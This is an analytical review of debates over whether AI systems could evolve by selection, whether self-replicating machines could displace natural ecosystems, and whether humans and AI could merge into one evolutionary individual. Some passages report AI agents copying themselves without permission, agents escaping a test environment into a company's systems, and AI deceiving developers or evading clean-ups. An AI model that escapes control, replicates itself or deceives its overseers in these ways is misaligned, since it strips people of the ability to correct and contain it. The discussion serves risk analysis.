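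Selection acts slowly on large AI models, as it does on companies. A line of models with two releases a year goes through twenty generations in a decade, in which a variant with a 10% advantage would grow from 1% to about 6% of the population, and engineers rework each release. Selection can act quickly on programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory, provided that they make heritable errors and that old copies get deleted. Agents built on AI models are harder to classify, because their prompts, stored memories and tools can pass from one agent to another in seconds, but the copies can be exact.

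Rana and Singh list five properties to check in such cases: whether the system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in a heritable form, whether anything alters them, whether rewards or markets favour some versions, and whether the system has access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world. They cite Continual Harness, a method by which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. This is an individual learning. It would become a lineage if later agents started from copies of what the first had learned and some copies multiplied more than others.

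### When less selection would do

Yudkowsky's conditions don't rule out simple but dangerous changes, such as the robot losing the circuit that stops it from copying itself. Its advantage would be far larger than any in the table. But this objection applies only to traits that a small change to an existing machine could produce.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support the idea, familiar from the debate over Gaia, that selection can act on things that don't reproduce. Yudkowsky could accept that this applies even to his stars without changing his view about intricate design.

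Speed is a better reason to doubt that his argument will hold for long. *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a LessWrong discussion, treats the 3.4 billion years that evolution took to produce humans as only an upper bound, and suggests that selection among fully autonomous AIs could work much faster. The table supports the general point, because the time required depends on the length of a generation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects evolvable AI to pass on what it learns and to redesign itself. Both abilities would reduce the number of generations needed, but by Yudkowsky's accounting most of the information would then come from design.

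### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich make an argument that doesn't depend on counting generations. They grant Hendrycks that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that we can infer little from this about what AI systems will be like. We would also need to know where the process falls on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions.

Boudry and Friederich begin with variation. Cells correct most of their copying mistakes, leaving at most about one error per ten billion base pairs, and evolution works on the small errors that remain. Hendrycks doesn't explain whether new AI variants will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes, or whether the changes will be small. Boudry and Friederich expect many to be large, because engineers can replace a whole component at once.

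Ancestry is the next difference. AI developers borrow from rivals, and openly published models make borrowing easier still. Lines of descent become tangled, and selection among them explains less. (Bacteria also swap genes, so this is a difference of degree.)

They give the most weight to foresight, which can enter when somebody produces a new variant and again when somebody decides which variants to keep. They think the second has more effect. Even if all the variation were random, someone choosing with a purpose could send the population in a direction it would never have taken in the wild. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and often killed dogs that attacked people. This process involved variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, but it produced dogs that were the opposite of selfish.

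Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, which they define by control of reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Large AI models were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People at OpenAI decided what to build and what to release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

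They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through. They say he uses Lewontin's broad definition to establish that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They agree with him that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little to whether the theory applies, but they think it is crucial for predicting the traits of AI systems. Hendrycks argues that market pressure takes the choice away from developers. I don't think this answers the objection well, because customers who want obedient software are part of the market.

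Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, however. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich also consider a system clever enough to work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. They answer that such a system must already be selfish to have a motive for pretending, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This defends their claim about evolution but doesn't make deception less dangerous, and they admit that people facing a catastrophe would take little comfort from knowing that natural selection hadn't caused it.

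Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too. But they acknowledge that regulators can list the ways a reactor fails far more easily than the ways a general-purpose AI might, and that engineers understand aircraft much better than neural networks. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect safer products when buyers and regulators can see the failures than when the failures are hidden.

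### The exchange of 2026

Müller and colleagues criticised this account when they set out the breeder and ecosystem scenarios in *PNAS*. Boudry answered in an essay and then in a letter to the journal, and they replied to the letter in July. Their distinction between the two scenarios is close to his between domesticated and feral AI, so the two sides disagree mostly about which situation we are in and how stable it is.

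They objected first that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They thought this looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of medieval growers and dog owners made their own choices, often without a long-term plan, and their different aims produced different breeds. He argued that AI systems are less likely to converge on selfishness when many people select them for many purposes.

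He is right that having many selectors is different from having none. But one dangerous lineage could do the damage even if the average AI system were docile, and a greater variety of aims makes it more likely that somebody will select for something harmful. Müller and colleagues made a similar point about the stages after release, arguing that a company may select for docility while platforms select for engagement and criminals select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry called this breeding by bad actors and compared it to cigarette companies making their products more addictive. He argued that the harm would come from human intentions and that calling the software "selfish" would add nothing to the explanation.

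Boudry also answered their worry that breeding for cognitive capacity, unlike breeding for milk, erodes human control. He replied that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example counts against the idea that all cognitive improvement brings a desire for power. It doesn't test the claim about control, though, because playing better chess doesn't help a program deceive its operator or find another computer to run on. Chess skill resembles milk yield in that respect. Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as narrow and note that the program has no idea what it is or how people trained it. The systems that worry Müller and colleagues would be better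 at planning, persuasion and writing code. Such a system might use any of these skills to get around a restriction while doing an ordinary assigned task, without any desire to dominate.

The two sides also disagreed about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues thought the Darwin Gödel Machine was moving towards it. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. The process can improve the system's own ability to write code. Boudry pointed out that people chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents have descendants. Yudkowsky's argument gives little reassurance about this system because it could go through many generations quickly, but the system remains domesticated as long as people set the tests and control the copying.

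In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Statistics support them. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that passes 10,000 independent tests could still fail about three times in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day if it were used a million times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, granted that developers probably won't understand the inner workings of future systems, but observed that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years. That shows people can select successfully without understanding the mechanism, but not that the failures would be tolerable, since a widely used AI system might do far more damage than a vicious dog.

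Müller and colleagues write that deceptive abilities, whether evolved or trained, give AI systems leverage over people and could help the systems replicate, but Boudry thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception, by continuing the kinds of stories they learned from human text. When a moth's wing pattern fools a bird, the genes behind the pattern become more common. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed language model and expects developers to train deceptive behaviour out of the next release. However, retraining removes only the deception that developers detect, and people misled by a false statement are no better off if the system gained nothing from it.

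Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accepted that these abilities hadn't come from evolution but thought they could make evolution possible. A reader of Boudry's essay added an incident from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called their behaviour functional self-preservation and replication. The agents had plainly escaped control, but evolution would also require them to leave altered copies that passed on their alterations and multiplied at different rates, which the reader didn't describe.

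In their broadest argument, Müller and colleagues replied that when informed experts think society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answered that a rule which considers only the harm a technology might do ignores the harm of going without it. He blames such reasoning for opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, and for the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine in several countries. He accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. His objection is strong against halting AI development in general, which could give up large benefits. It is much weaker against banning the release of self-replicating agents, a measure he supports, because that would give up comparatively little.

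By the end, both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and that people must keep control of how AI systems reproduce. Neither side claims that such evolution has already produced a dangerous AI. They also agree that attempts to wipe out a feral population would favour the copies best at evading them. For example, if each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of evasive ones, and the survivors regrow after each round, evasive copies will go from one in a thousand to half the population in three rounds.

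They still disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute central control over AI reproduction. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, with the exception of the large animals that our ancestors drove to extinction, but he expects AIs that remain under human control to oppose the feral ones. His forecast therefore depends on the controlled AIs being at least nearly as capable as the feral ones.

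### Organisms, machines and the age of design

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave another reason to think that designed things might not evolve. According to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he argued that an evolvable system must regularly tolerate significant, uncoordinated structural changes and sometimes benefit from them. It must keep working and stay competitive after every change. Unlike living things, machines don't have to meet this condition.

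If a mutation makes a leg bone slightly longer, muscle, skin and blood vessels can grow to fit it, but a slightly longer piston may jam an engine unless other parts change at the same time. If three changes are necessary and each has a one-in-a-million chance, all three will occur together about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, whereas an engineer can make them all in an afternoon.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that could copy themselves, uses Drexler's contrast to argue that replication doesn't require the ability to evolve. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who explains that living things are good at evolving because they evolved themselves, whereas human designers skip over large regions of possible designs and arrive at precise patterns that break easily.

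Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* objects that the body needn't tolerate random change, because evolution alters the genome. Whether a system can evolve depends on whether small changes in its instructions often lead to other working designs. A machine built from rigid parts could therefore evolve if its instructions specified matching parts together, so that, for example, one change lengthened both a piston and its cylinder.

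The contrast also fits AI models less well than it fits engines. A random change to ordinary code often breaks the program, but small changes to a neural network's weights usually alter its behaviour only a little, and developers routinely fine-tune and merge models. A system that can rewrite its own code can also make several coordinated changes at once. Brittleness makes evolution by random mutation unlikely, but it doesn't prevent selection among versions that a designer has produced.

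The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that design is replacing replication as the main source of new intelligent things. He argues that living things reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas whoever designs a mind can understand and change it. Boudry and Friederich describe a similar trend among mammals. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammal biomass, and breeding, medicine and falling birth and death rates have weakened blind selection among them. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent AI would submit to a process as clumsy as blind selection when it could design its own successors.

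The argument is plausible for a single AI with no competitors. Its claim about understanding is less secure, since today's developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do. Design also doesn't end copying, because anyone with successful software can run it on a million computers. And if several AIs designed their own successors, scarcity would still cause selection among the designs, which seems to be what Metzger had in mind.

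## The case that artificial systems would displace natural ecosystems

Metzger's competing designers would need somewhere to put their machines, and so would a single AI with no rivals. Whatever energy, matter and space the machines take may no longer be available to forests, reefs and other natural ecosystems. The fear that self-copying machines could displace all biological life is more than a century old, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites warnings from every decade between the 1910s and the 2000s. Most versions of the argument rest on four premises:

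1. Artificial systems need energy, matter and space, which living things also need.
2. They can use these resources better than organisms can, or can work in conditions that would kill organisms.
3. They expand until something limits them.
4. Nothing stops them before natural ecosystems have lost what they need.

None of the premises is about intelligence or hostility, or about how the loss would happen. Machines might compete with organisms as one species competes with another, owners might clear land to build on it, or heat and pollution might ruin a habitat that nobody wanted to use. Only competition between populations needs evolutionary theory to explain it. If a company clears a forest for a factory, its decision explains the loss, and chemistry is enough to explain why a mine's waste kills the fish downstream.

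### Drexler's plants and bacteria

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives the purest example of competition. Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves in the open air. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This disaster is popularly called grey goo.

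The artificial plants take sunlight and ground from real plants, and animals starve as a result, while the artificial bacteria eat the organisms themselves, which is closer to predation. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that runaway replication faced too many barriers, partly because the chemicals in nature are too varied for one machine to feed on all of them. This variety is a strong objection to the bacteria but a much weaker one to the plants, which would need only sunlight, air, water and some minerals.

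In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) also thought that a machine able to consume everything would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was very unlikely to arise by accident. He saw a greater near-term risk in simple replicators that consume one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in road asphalt. These replicators would be disastrous for transport but would leave most ecosystems unharmed.

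### Machines that outbid living things

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected a similar outcome from ordinary economic competition. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that machines able to build and improve themselves would beat human DNA in an evolutionary race. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes Moravec's explanation from the later book *Robot*. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people could no longer afford to live.

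Moravec was writing about people, but the argument applies even more directly to ecosystems. People can earn wages or own property, and so bid for land, but a forest can't. It survives because its owner or the law protects it, or because nobody has yet found a profitable use for the land. If a hectare earned $500 a year under crops and $5,000 under machines, many farmers would sell, and the owner of a forest that earned nothing would have even more reason to.

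Moravec compared robots to the North American mammals that entered South America after the isthmus of Panama rose. In his account, these placental mammals had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. This simplifies the history. Opossums, which are marsupials, still live across South America, and one species has spread as far north as Canada. Many of the southern mammals that died out, including the native hoofed ones, weren't marsupials at all. The comparison also assumes, without showing it, that robots would compete with living things as the mammals competed with each other. The rival mammals ate the same kinds of food, which robots don't eat.

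Moravec's economic argument holds without the comparison, but it assumes a completely free market. He acknowledged that the market isn't completely free, and thought governments could tax robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he predicted that high taxes on large, dangerous plants would drive heavy industry into space. People could stay on Earth and live in ecological preserves if they liked. But in space, he expected machines beyond the reach of voters and tax collectors to consume neighbours that fell behind. The Earth would be safe only as long as its inhabitants could keep such machines away.

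Moravec's companies still sell to people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considered what might happen if companies stopped doing so. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories without any human customers.

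His simplest example has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot contains two tonnes of steel and mines enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then provides enough steel for one and a half new ones, and a hundred robots become about 1.1 billion after 40 robot lifetimes. But real robots also need motors, chips and fuel. If one essential part has to come from outside, growth stops when the supplier stops selling it.

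Alexander doubted that such a loop would form. The first companies have to sell to people, later companies sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. It would have to happen by accident, and he gives a small example in which two pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. That loop only changed a number on a web page, whereas a production loop would need somebody to keep supplying it with steel, power and land. He didn't expect the future to look like this, mainly because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive too suddenly for an economy to grow up around it.

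Ecosystems could suffer long before the last human customer disappeared. Alexander thought an automated corporation would certainly pave over the Amazon if that were profitable, and he pointed out that companies run by people already do such things. If Brazil banned it, a sufficiently intelligent corporation would look for a loophole. The corporation would be converting the land deliberately, and the damage would be the same whether its products went to families or to other machines.

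### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who works on AI safety, argue that good intentions and good design couldn't prevent displacement. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, applies to machinery that can maintain and reproduce all its own parts without people. The substrate is the physical material a system is made from. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, evolutionary pressure would gradually change such machinery so that it expands itself. Over the long term this would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, so the only safe course would be never to build the machinery.

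The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The machinery's parts vary, and they affect their surroundings in more ways than any controller can track.
2. Some of these effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Machine parts need different conditions from living things. *The Control Problem* gives the example that hardware can handle, and needs, a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body can.
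4. Correction never fully keeps up, so the surroundings drift towards whatever suits the hardware.

Nobody has to plan this displacement. For example, one design of pump might leak a chemical that slows corrosion around it. Those pumps would outlast the others, and an automated factory that copied whichever pumps lasted longest would build more of them, even if the chemical poisoned every living thing nearby.

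*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary whose author takes no side, adds the premise that keeping such machinery aimed at its original goals would require more control than any system can have. Most of the dispute is about this premise, which the summary doesn't try to prove. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender of the theory replied that there was no point in formalising the reasoning until readers had grasped the premises.

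Several readers thought the premise was false. One wrote in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that backups can cancel small errors before they build up. Another argued that an AI that shared our aims and had no rivals would foresee the drift and prevent it. Defenders replied that error correction works well for bits in a computer's memory but poorly at higher levels, where it is often unclear what counts as an error. They also said that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. One cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight despite inspections meant to prevent this.

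The Boeing case shows that controls fail, but an occasional failure doesn't have to start a runaway process. Suppose that harmful parts, like the rule-breaking agents in the reply to Hendrycks, make 5% more copies than normal ones, and that inspectors remove 10% of them every generation. If one part in a million also turns harmful each generation, the harmful share will settle at about 18 in a million, unless the removal rate falls below the same threshold of about 4.8%.

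So the theory needs a reason to expect detection to fall that low. One possible reason is that clean-ups favour the copies best at evading them, as Boudry and his critics agreed. But inspectors can improve too, and neither the theory's defenders nor its critics have estimated whether evasion or detection would improve faster.

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between machines and carbon-based life would have to be perfect for all time, because a single small, brief gap would let through a new machine "species" that could consume the entire living world. This assumes that nobody could destroy the escaped machines while there were still few of them.

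Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that self-copying systems could compete with people for resources they both need, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. This argument relies on less theory to reach a similar danger, but it concerns people's needs. Whether such systems would also take what ecosystems need depends on which resources the two share.

### Which resource would run short?

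Competitive exclusion requires two populations to be limited by the same resource. Copies of a program compete with other programs for memory and processor time, which trees don't use. They affect a forest only if demand for computing leads someone to build a data centre or power station there. Building there is the owner's decision, even if selection among the programs created the demand.

Whether physical machines would displace natural ecosystems depends on what the machines are made of. Freitas compared the materials in proposed nanorobots with those in living things and in rock. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only about 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter also releases energy when broken down, unlike ordinary rock. Organisms would therefore be a rich source of carbon and energy for machines built mostly of diamond-like carbon. Aluminium makes up about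 8% of the crust but almost none of the human body. A machine made of aluminium or silicon would gain little by consuming a forest, although it might still compete with the forest for land or sunlight. Engineered microbes would compete much more closely with natural ones because they would need most of the same resources.

Sharing a resource isn't enough for displacement either, since something else may run out first. A forested island of 100 hectares might have enough copper for only 30 machines, each of which occupies one hectare. The machines will stop at 30 however efficiently they use sunlight, and the forest will keep the other 70 hectares. If engineers find a substitute for copper, the machines will spread until they have taken those 70 hectares too.

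It is also hard to say when a machine uses a resource "better" than an organism does. A solar panel turns more of the sunlight that reaches it into useful energy than a leaf does. But a leaf belongs to a plant that builds and repairs itself from air, water and soil, while a panel depends on mines, factories and installers. Competition would depend on how much new machinery a hectare of sunlight could support after powering all the mining, manufacturing and installation.

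The toughness of machines can benefit ecosystems. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec noted that the sunlit vacuum of space suits machines but kills organisms. He also expected automated companies to look for cheap sites that people would find too hot, too dry or too poisonous. A factory in such a place displaces very little. Toughness becomes a threat if the machinery makes other places just as harsh, as Landry and Ellen predict, or if the empty places fill up, as Moravec expected. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that less and less of the robots' territory would remain undeveloped, and that success would increasingly depend on finding more refined uses for the matter and space already available.

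### What might stop the expansion

Every expanding population eventually stops growing, but it may displace other life first. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* dismisses grey goo because self-copying machines, like bacteria, couldn't travel far without being carried and would soon run out of raw material. But distance hasn't confined bacteria, and Freitas considered it a weak barrier to tiny replicators, since wind could carry them around the world from a single release site in about a month.

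He found stronger limits in chemistry and heat. The designs he examined need far more sulphur than their surroundings contain, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, much as a shortage of iron slows plankton growth in much of the open ocean. Replicators that doubled every 100 seconds or so could in theory convert the whole biosphere in about two hours, but building each kilogram of machine would release roughly 100 megajoules of heat. If the Earth's average surface temperature could rise no higher than 27 °C, heat would begin to slow the replicators after they had converted only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

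These limits constrain the machines much more than they protect living things. Freitas's replicators could no longer use ordinary wet chemistry once their surroundings reached the boiling point of water, but most plants and animals would have died long before that. Regrowth would give living things some defence, and Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year to outpace it.

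He thought the most important limit was people's determination to stop the machines. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to finish, and faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to notice. The slowness or the heat would help people stop a secret outbreak if they were watching and had a defence ready. Neither would stop owners from displacing ecosystems openly, since a new mine or solar farm is already visible and the people who build it usually have permission. Whether they stop depends on planning law, taxes and the price of land. Pollution rules matter in the same way for unintended damage.

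Ecologists who have considered nearer-term machines expect something less dramatic. Rillig, Armitage and colleagues, in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity*, think machines are unlikely to control most natural ecosystems to any great extent in the foreseeable future. They consider farms and cities, which people have already transformed, the most likely candidates. The risks they list for wilder places are mostly side effects, such as electronic waste, growing demand for power and robots that stray in from neighboring farmland. They also suggest that machines could protect biodiversity by removing invasive species and planting native ones. Machines could therefore control an ecosystem without displacing it, and a forest full of planting robots may be healthier than one without them.

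### Whether machines would still need ecosystems

Machines that depended on living ecosystems would harm themselves by destroying them. People damage ecosystems they depend on, so dependence wouldn't guarantee restraint, but it would weaken the argument for complete displacement. The closest evidence comes from research on ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, such as pollination, clean water and a stable climate. Ball (2026), in *The Conservation Conversation*, describes two attempts to find out whether technology could replace these services. In one, the British ecologist Alistair Fitter concluded in 2013 that most of them were either irreplaceable or prohibitively expensive to replace.

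An international team led by Shoshanah Jacobs of the University of Guelph analysed nearly 35,000 articles on technology that imitates nature. More than 75% dealt with just five marketable services, including making fibres and biofuels and treating waste. Climate and water regulation, pollination, soil formation and nutrient cycling together accounted for less than 3%. The team concluded that technology could replace ecosystem services "partially, and not without risk". A robotic bee might carry pollen, for example, but it wouldn't do the other things that bees do for the plants and animals around them.

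Counting articles measures what researchers have worked on, so a neglected service isn't necessarily an impossible one to replace. The results also concern what people need. A robot doesn't eat, so it has no direct use for pollination or fertile soil. It may need cooling water and a tolerable climate, but ecosystems supply these only in part, and a machine on an asteroid would do without both. What Fitter and Jacobs provide is good evidence that an economy which still relies on human workers and customers can't afford to lose its ecosystems. They don't show that a fully self-sufficient machine economy would have the same need, and Landry and Ellen's theory is about exactly that kind of economy. (The scientist James Lovelock, by contrast, expected intelligent machines to need living things to keep the Earth cool.)

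### Which premises are empirical

Engineers can determine whether a particular machine needs the same things as organisms by listing the materials, power and land it uses. They can also measure whether it uses those resources better than the organisms living there, as long as they count the mines and factories that supply it. The premise about expansion can also be tested in principle, but the machine populations it describes don't exist yet. An early sign of them would be an automated industry that made a growing share of its own parts and energy and sold less and less to people.

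The claim that nothing will stop the machines in time is only partly empirical. Researchers can study how often laws have prevented profitable land clearing, or how quickly monitors detect a test release of a harmless replicator. But the outcome also depends on what people choose to protect, which they haven't decided yet. Landry and Ellen's claim that no possible system could have enough control covers every machine that anyone could ever build, so experiments could make it more or less believable, but only a proof could establish it.

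## The case that humans, machines and nature will depend on one another

Competition doesn't always end with one side losing. In a transition in individuality, which is a type of major evolutionary transition, separate reproducers join to form a new evolutionary individual. Some writers expect people and AI to join in this way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also appeal to major transitions but fear that AI might replace people, so the theory alone doesn't show which outcome is more likely. James Lovelock makes a separate argument, based on climate, that machines will depend on living nature.

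### How two microbes became one cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi contain a nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, and usually mitochondria, which release energy from food. According to *The Origins of GPCRs*, the dominant view is that these cells began as a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and an oxygen-using bacterium. Mitochondria descend from the bacterium. They still have a small circular genome, and their machinery for making proteins resembles that of bacteria.

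The partnership probably began loosely, and the two microbes may even have harmed each other. This changed when one cell came to live inside the other. A bacterium can damage a neighbour and move on, but if it can only reach the next generation inside its host, killing the host costs it its own descendants. In general, according to *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, selection may favour the pair over microbes that live alone once offspring inherit both partners together more often than chance would predict.

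Partners that come to depend on each other completely usually lose the ability to live apart, as *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* points out. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands.

### Rainey's inherited devices

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, thinks people and AI could form a pair of this kind. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he first considered whether human societies could become superorganisms like beehives. He found this very unlikely, because societies compete but don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

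A partnership between a person and an AI device needs only a way for children to inherit it, because people already reproduce and inherit traits. Rainey argues that outside conditions can supply this, an idea he calls ecological scaffolding.

He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and started two new wells from each survivor, with about 100 cells per well. After 35 rounds the communities were still yellow. When the experimenters chose wells at random instead, the green strain, which grew faster, took over completely.

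Nothing bound the bacteria to one another. The wells kept the communities separate, and the experimenters reproduced them. Rainey expects that, with more time, the strains would evolve interactions that kept the mixture stable without help. Computer models support this prediction, but the experiment didn't show it.

His proposal for people and AI goes as follows:

1. AI devices influence their owners' health, travel, purchases and choice of partner, and therefore how many children they have.
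2. Each device's algorithms adapt to its owner, so the devices come to differ.
3. When the owner has a child, somebody copies the contents of the parent's device onto a device for the child.
4. A law or custom requires everyone to carry a device and pass on its contents.
5. Successful pairs then leave more pairs like themselves, so selection acts on person and device together.
6. Over many generations, the partners become so dependent on each other that the law or custom is no longer necessary.

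For example, one family's assistant might become unusually good at spotting a dangerous childhood illness. More of the family's children would survive, and each would receive a copy of the assistant, so the family's genes and its software would spread together.

Parents could pass AI on to their children without anyone building it into eggs or sperm. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their applications and subscriptions. He thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, because mixing two parents' versions could create conflicts between the versions. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter the software so that families served its goals.

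Hammers affect their owners' lives too, and parents can leave them to their children. But Rainey argues that a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond, so a person and a hammer would adapt to each other much more slowly.

### A global AI, and a partner that began as a tool

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg extended the idea from family devices to a single AI system spread across the world. The system might rewrite its own code but would not copy itself, and it would persist because it coordinated people well. It would handle information, while people would provide energy, bodies and reproduction.

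*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists three developments as early signs of a transition to mutual dependence: AI already affects whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. Hochberg describes such a transition as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier ones also reduced the partners' autonomy and produced more stable forms of organisation. However, an arrangement can be stable as a whole and still be bad for one of the partners.

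A single global system also has the problem that critics found in Gaia: it has no rivals and no offspring. Bownds (2025), in the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, interprets the paper as suggesting that cultures combined with AI would compete with one another. They would then have rivals, but cultures, like societies, don't clearly leave offspring.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this point. He writes that a lasting AI infrastructure could change how selection acts on people, but that unless the combined system reproduces, it mostly falls short of being a new individual. He sees two better routes to one. AI systems might first reproduce by themselves and then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did. Or parents might pass AI to their children as part of raising them, which he considers the clearest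 candidate.

He calls a transition "autogenic" when the new part originates inside the lineage it later joins. AI would fit this definition because people made it as a tool, whereas the mitochondrion's ancestor was an independent microbe. Most things a lineage produces, such as duplicated genes, language and hammers, never become partners in a new individual. A few break away altogether, such as some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that now spread from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages. AI could remain a tool, break away as these cancers did, or become part of what people inherit.

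People may fail to notice a transition that involves AI because they still think of AI as a product. Having made AI also wouldn't guarantee that people stayed in charge, since the partner that arrived later may coordinate the whole.

Rainey also applies the idea to companies. Yudkowsky noted that a spin-off can't have a copy of its parent's chief executive. But if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and decision rules, somebody could set up a new office with new staff and a copy of that system. The new company might resemble its parent closely enough for selection to act on whole companies.

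### Would people and AI really reproduce together?

The coupling is almost perfect for mitochondria, because a child normally gets them from its mother and cannot replace them. Rainey's rule would require parents to pass on their software, but an AI assistant is easy to replace, and as he describes the rule, the child could still install something else. If 90% of children in each generation kept the family's assistant, only about 35% of family lines would still have an unbroken connection after ten generations. Many families also use the same underlying model, which its developer can update for all of them at once. A child might then inherit only some stored conversations and settings.

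The two partners also reproduce at very different speeds. A human generation takes about 25 years, and a developer releasing two models a year would release 50 in that time. This difference needn't prevent a transition, since the bacteria in the wells also divided many times between transfers. But software can move between families, while the bacteria were confined to their wells.

Suppose that 1% of families have an assistant so absorbing that its users have 10% fewer children. If only parents could pass it on, its share would fall to about 0.9% in one human generation of 25 years. If it also spread between friends, gaining 10% on its rivals each year, its share would rise to about 9% over the same period. Selection among families would still reduce its share, but far too slowly to stop the spread.

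Companies built around an AI system could avoid this delay, because they might copy themselves in weeks. However, the AI's reproduction would then depend on the company's, and not on whether any employee had children. Rainey expects such companies to choose, train and keep people who follow the AI's routines. They could instead replace those people with machines if machines became cheaper.

### What the human partner could lose

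Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Genetic change of that kind would take many generations, but skills could disappear within one or two if people stopped learning to navigate, calculate or run a power station because AI did it for them.

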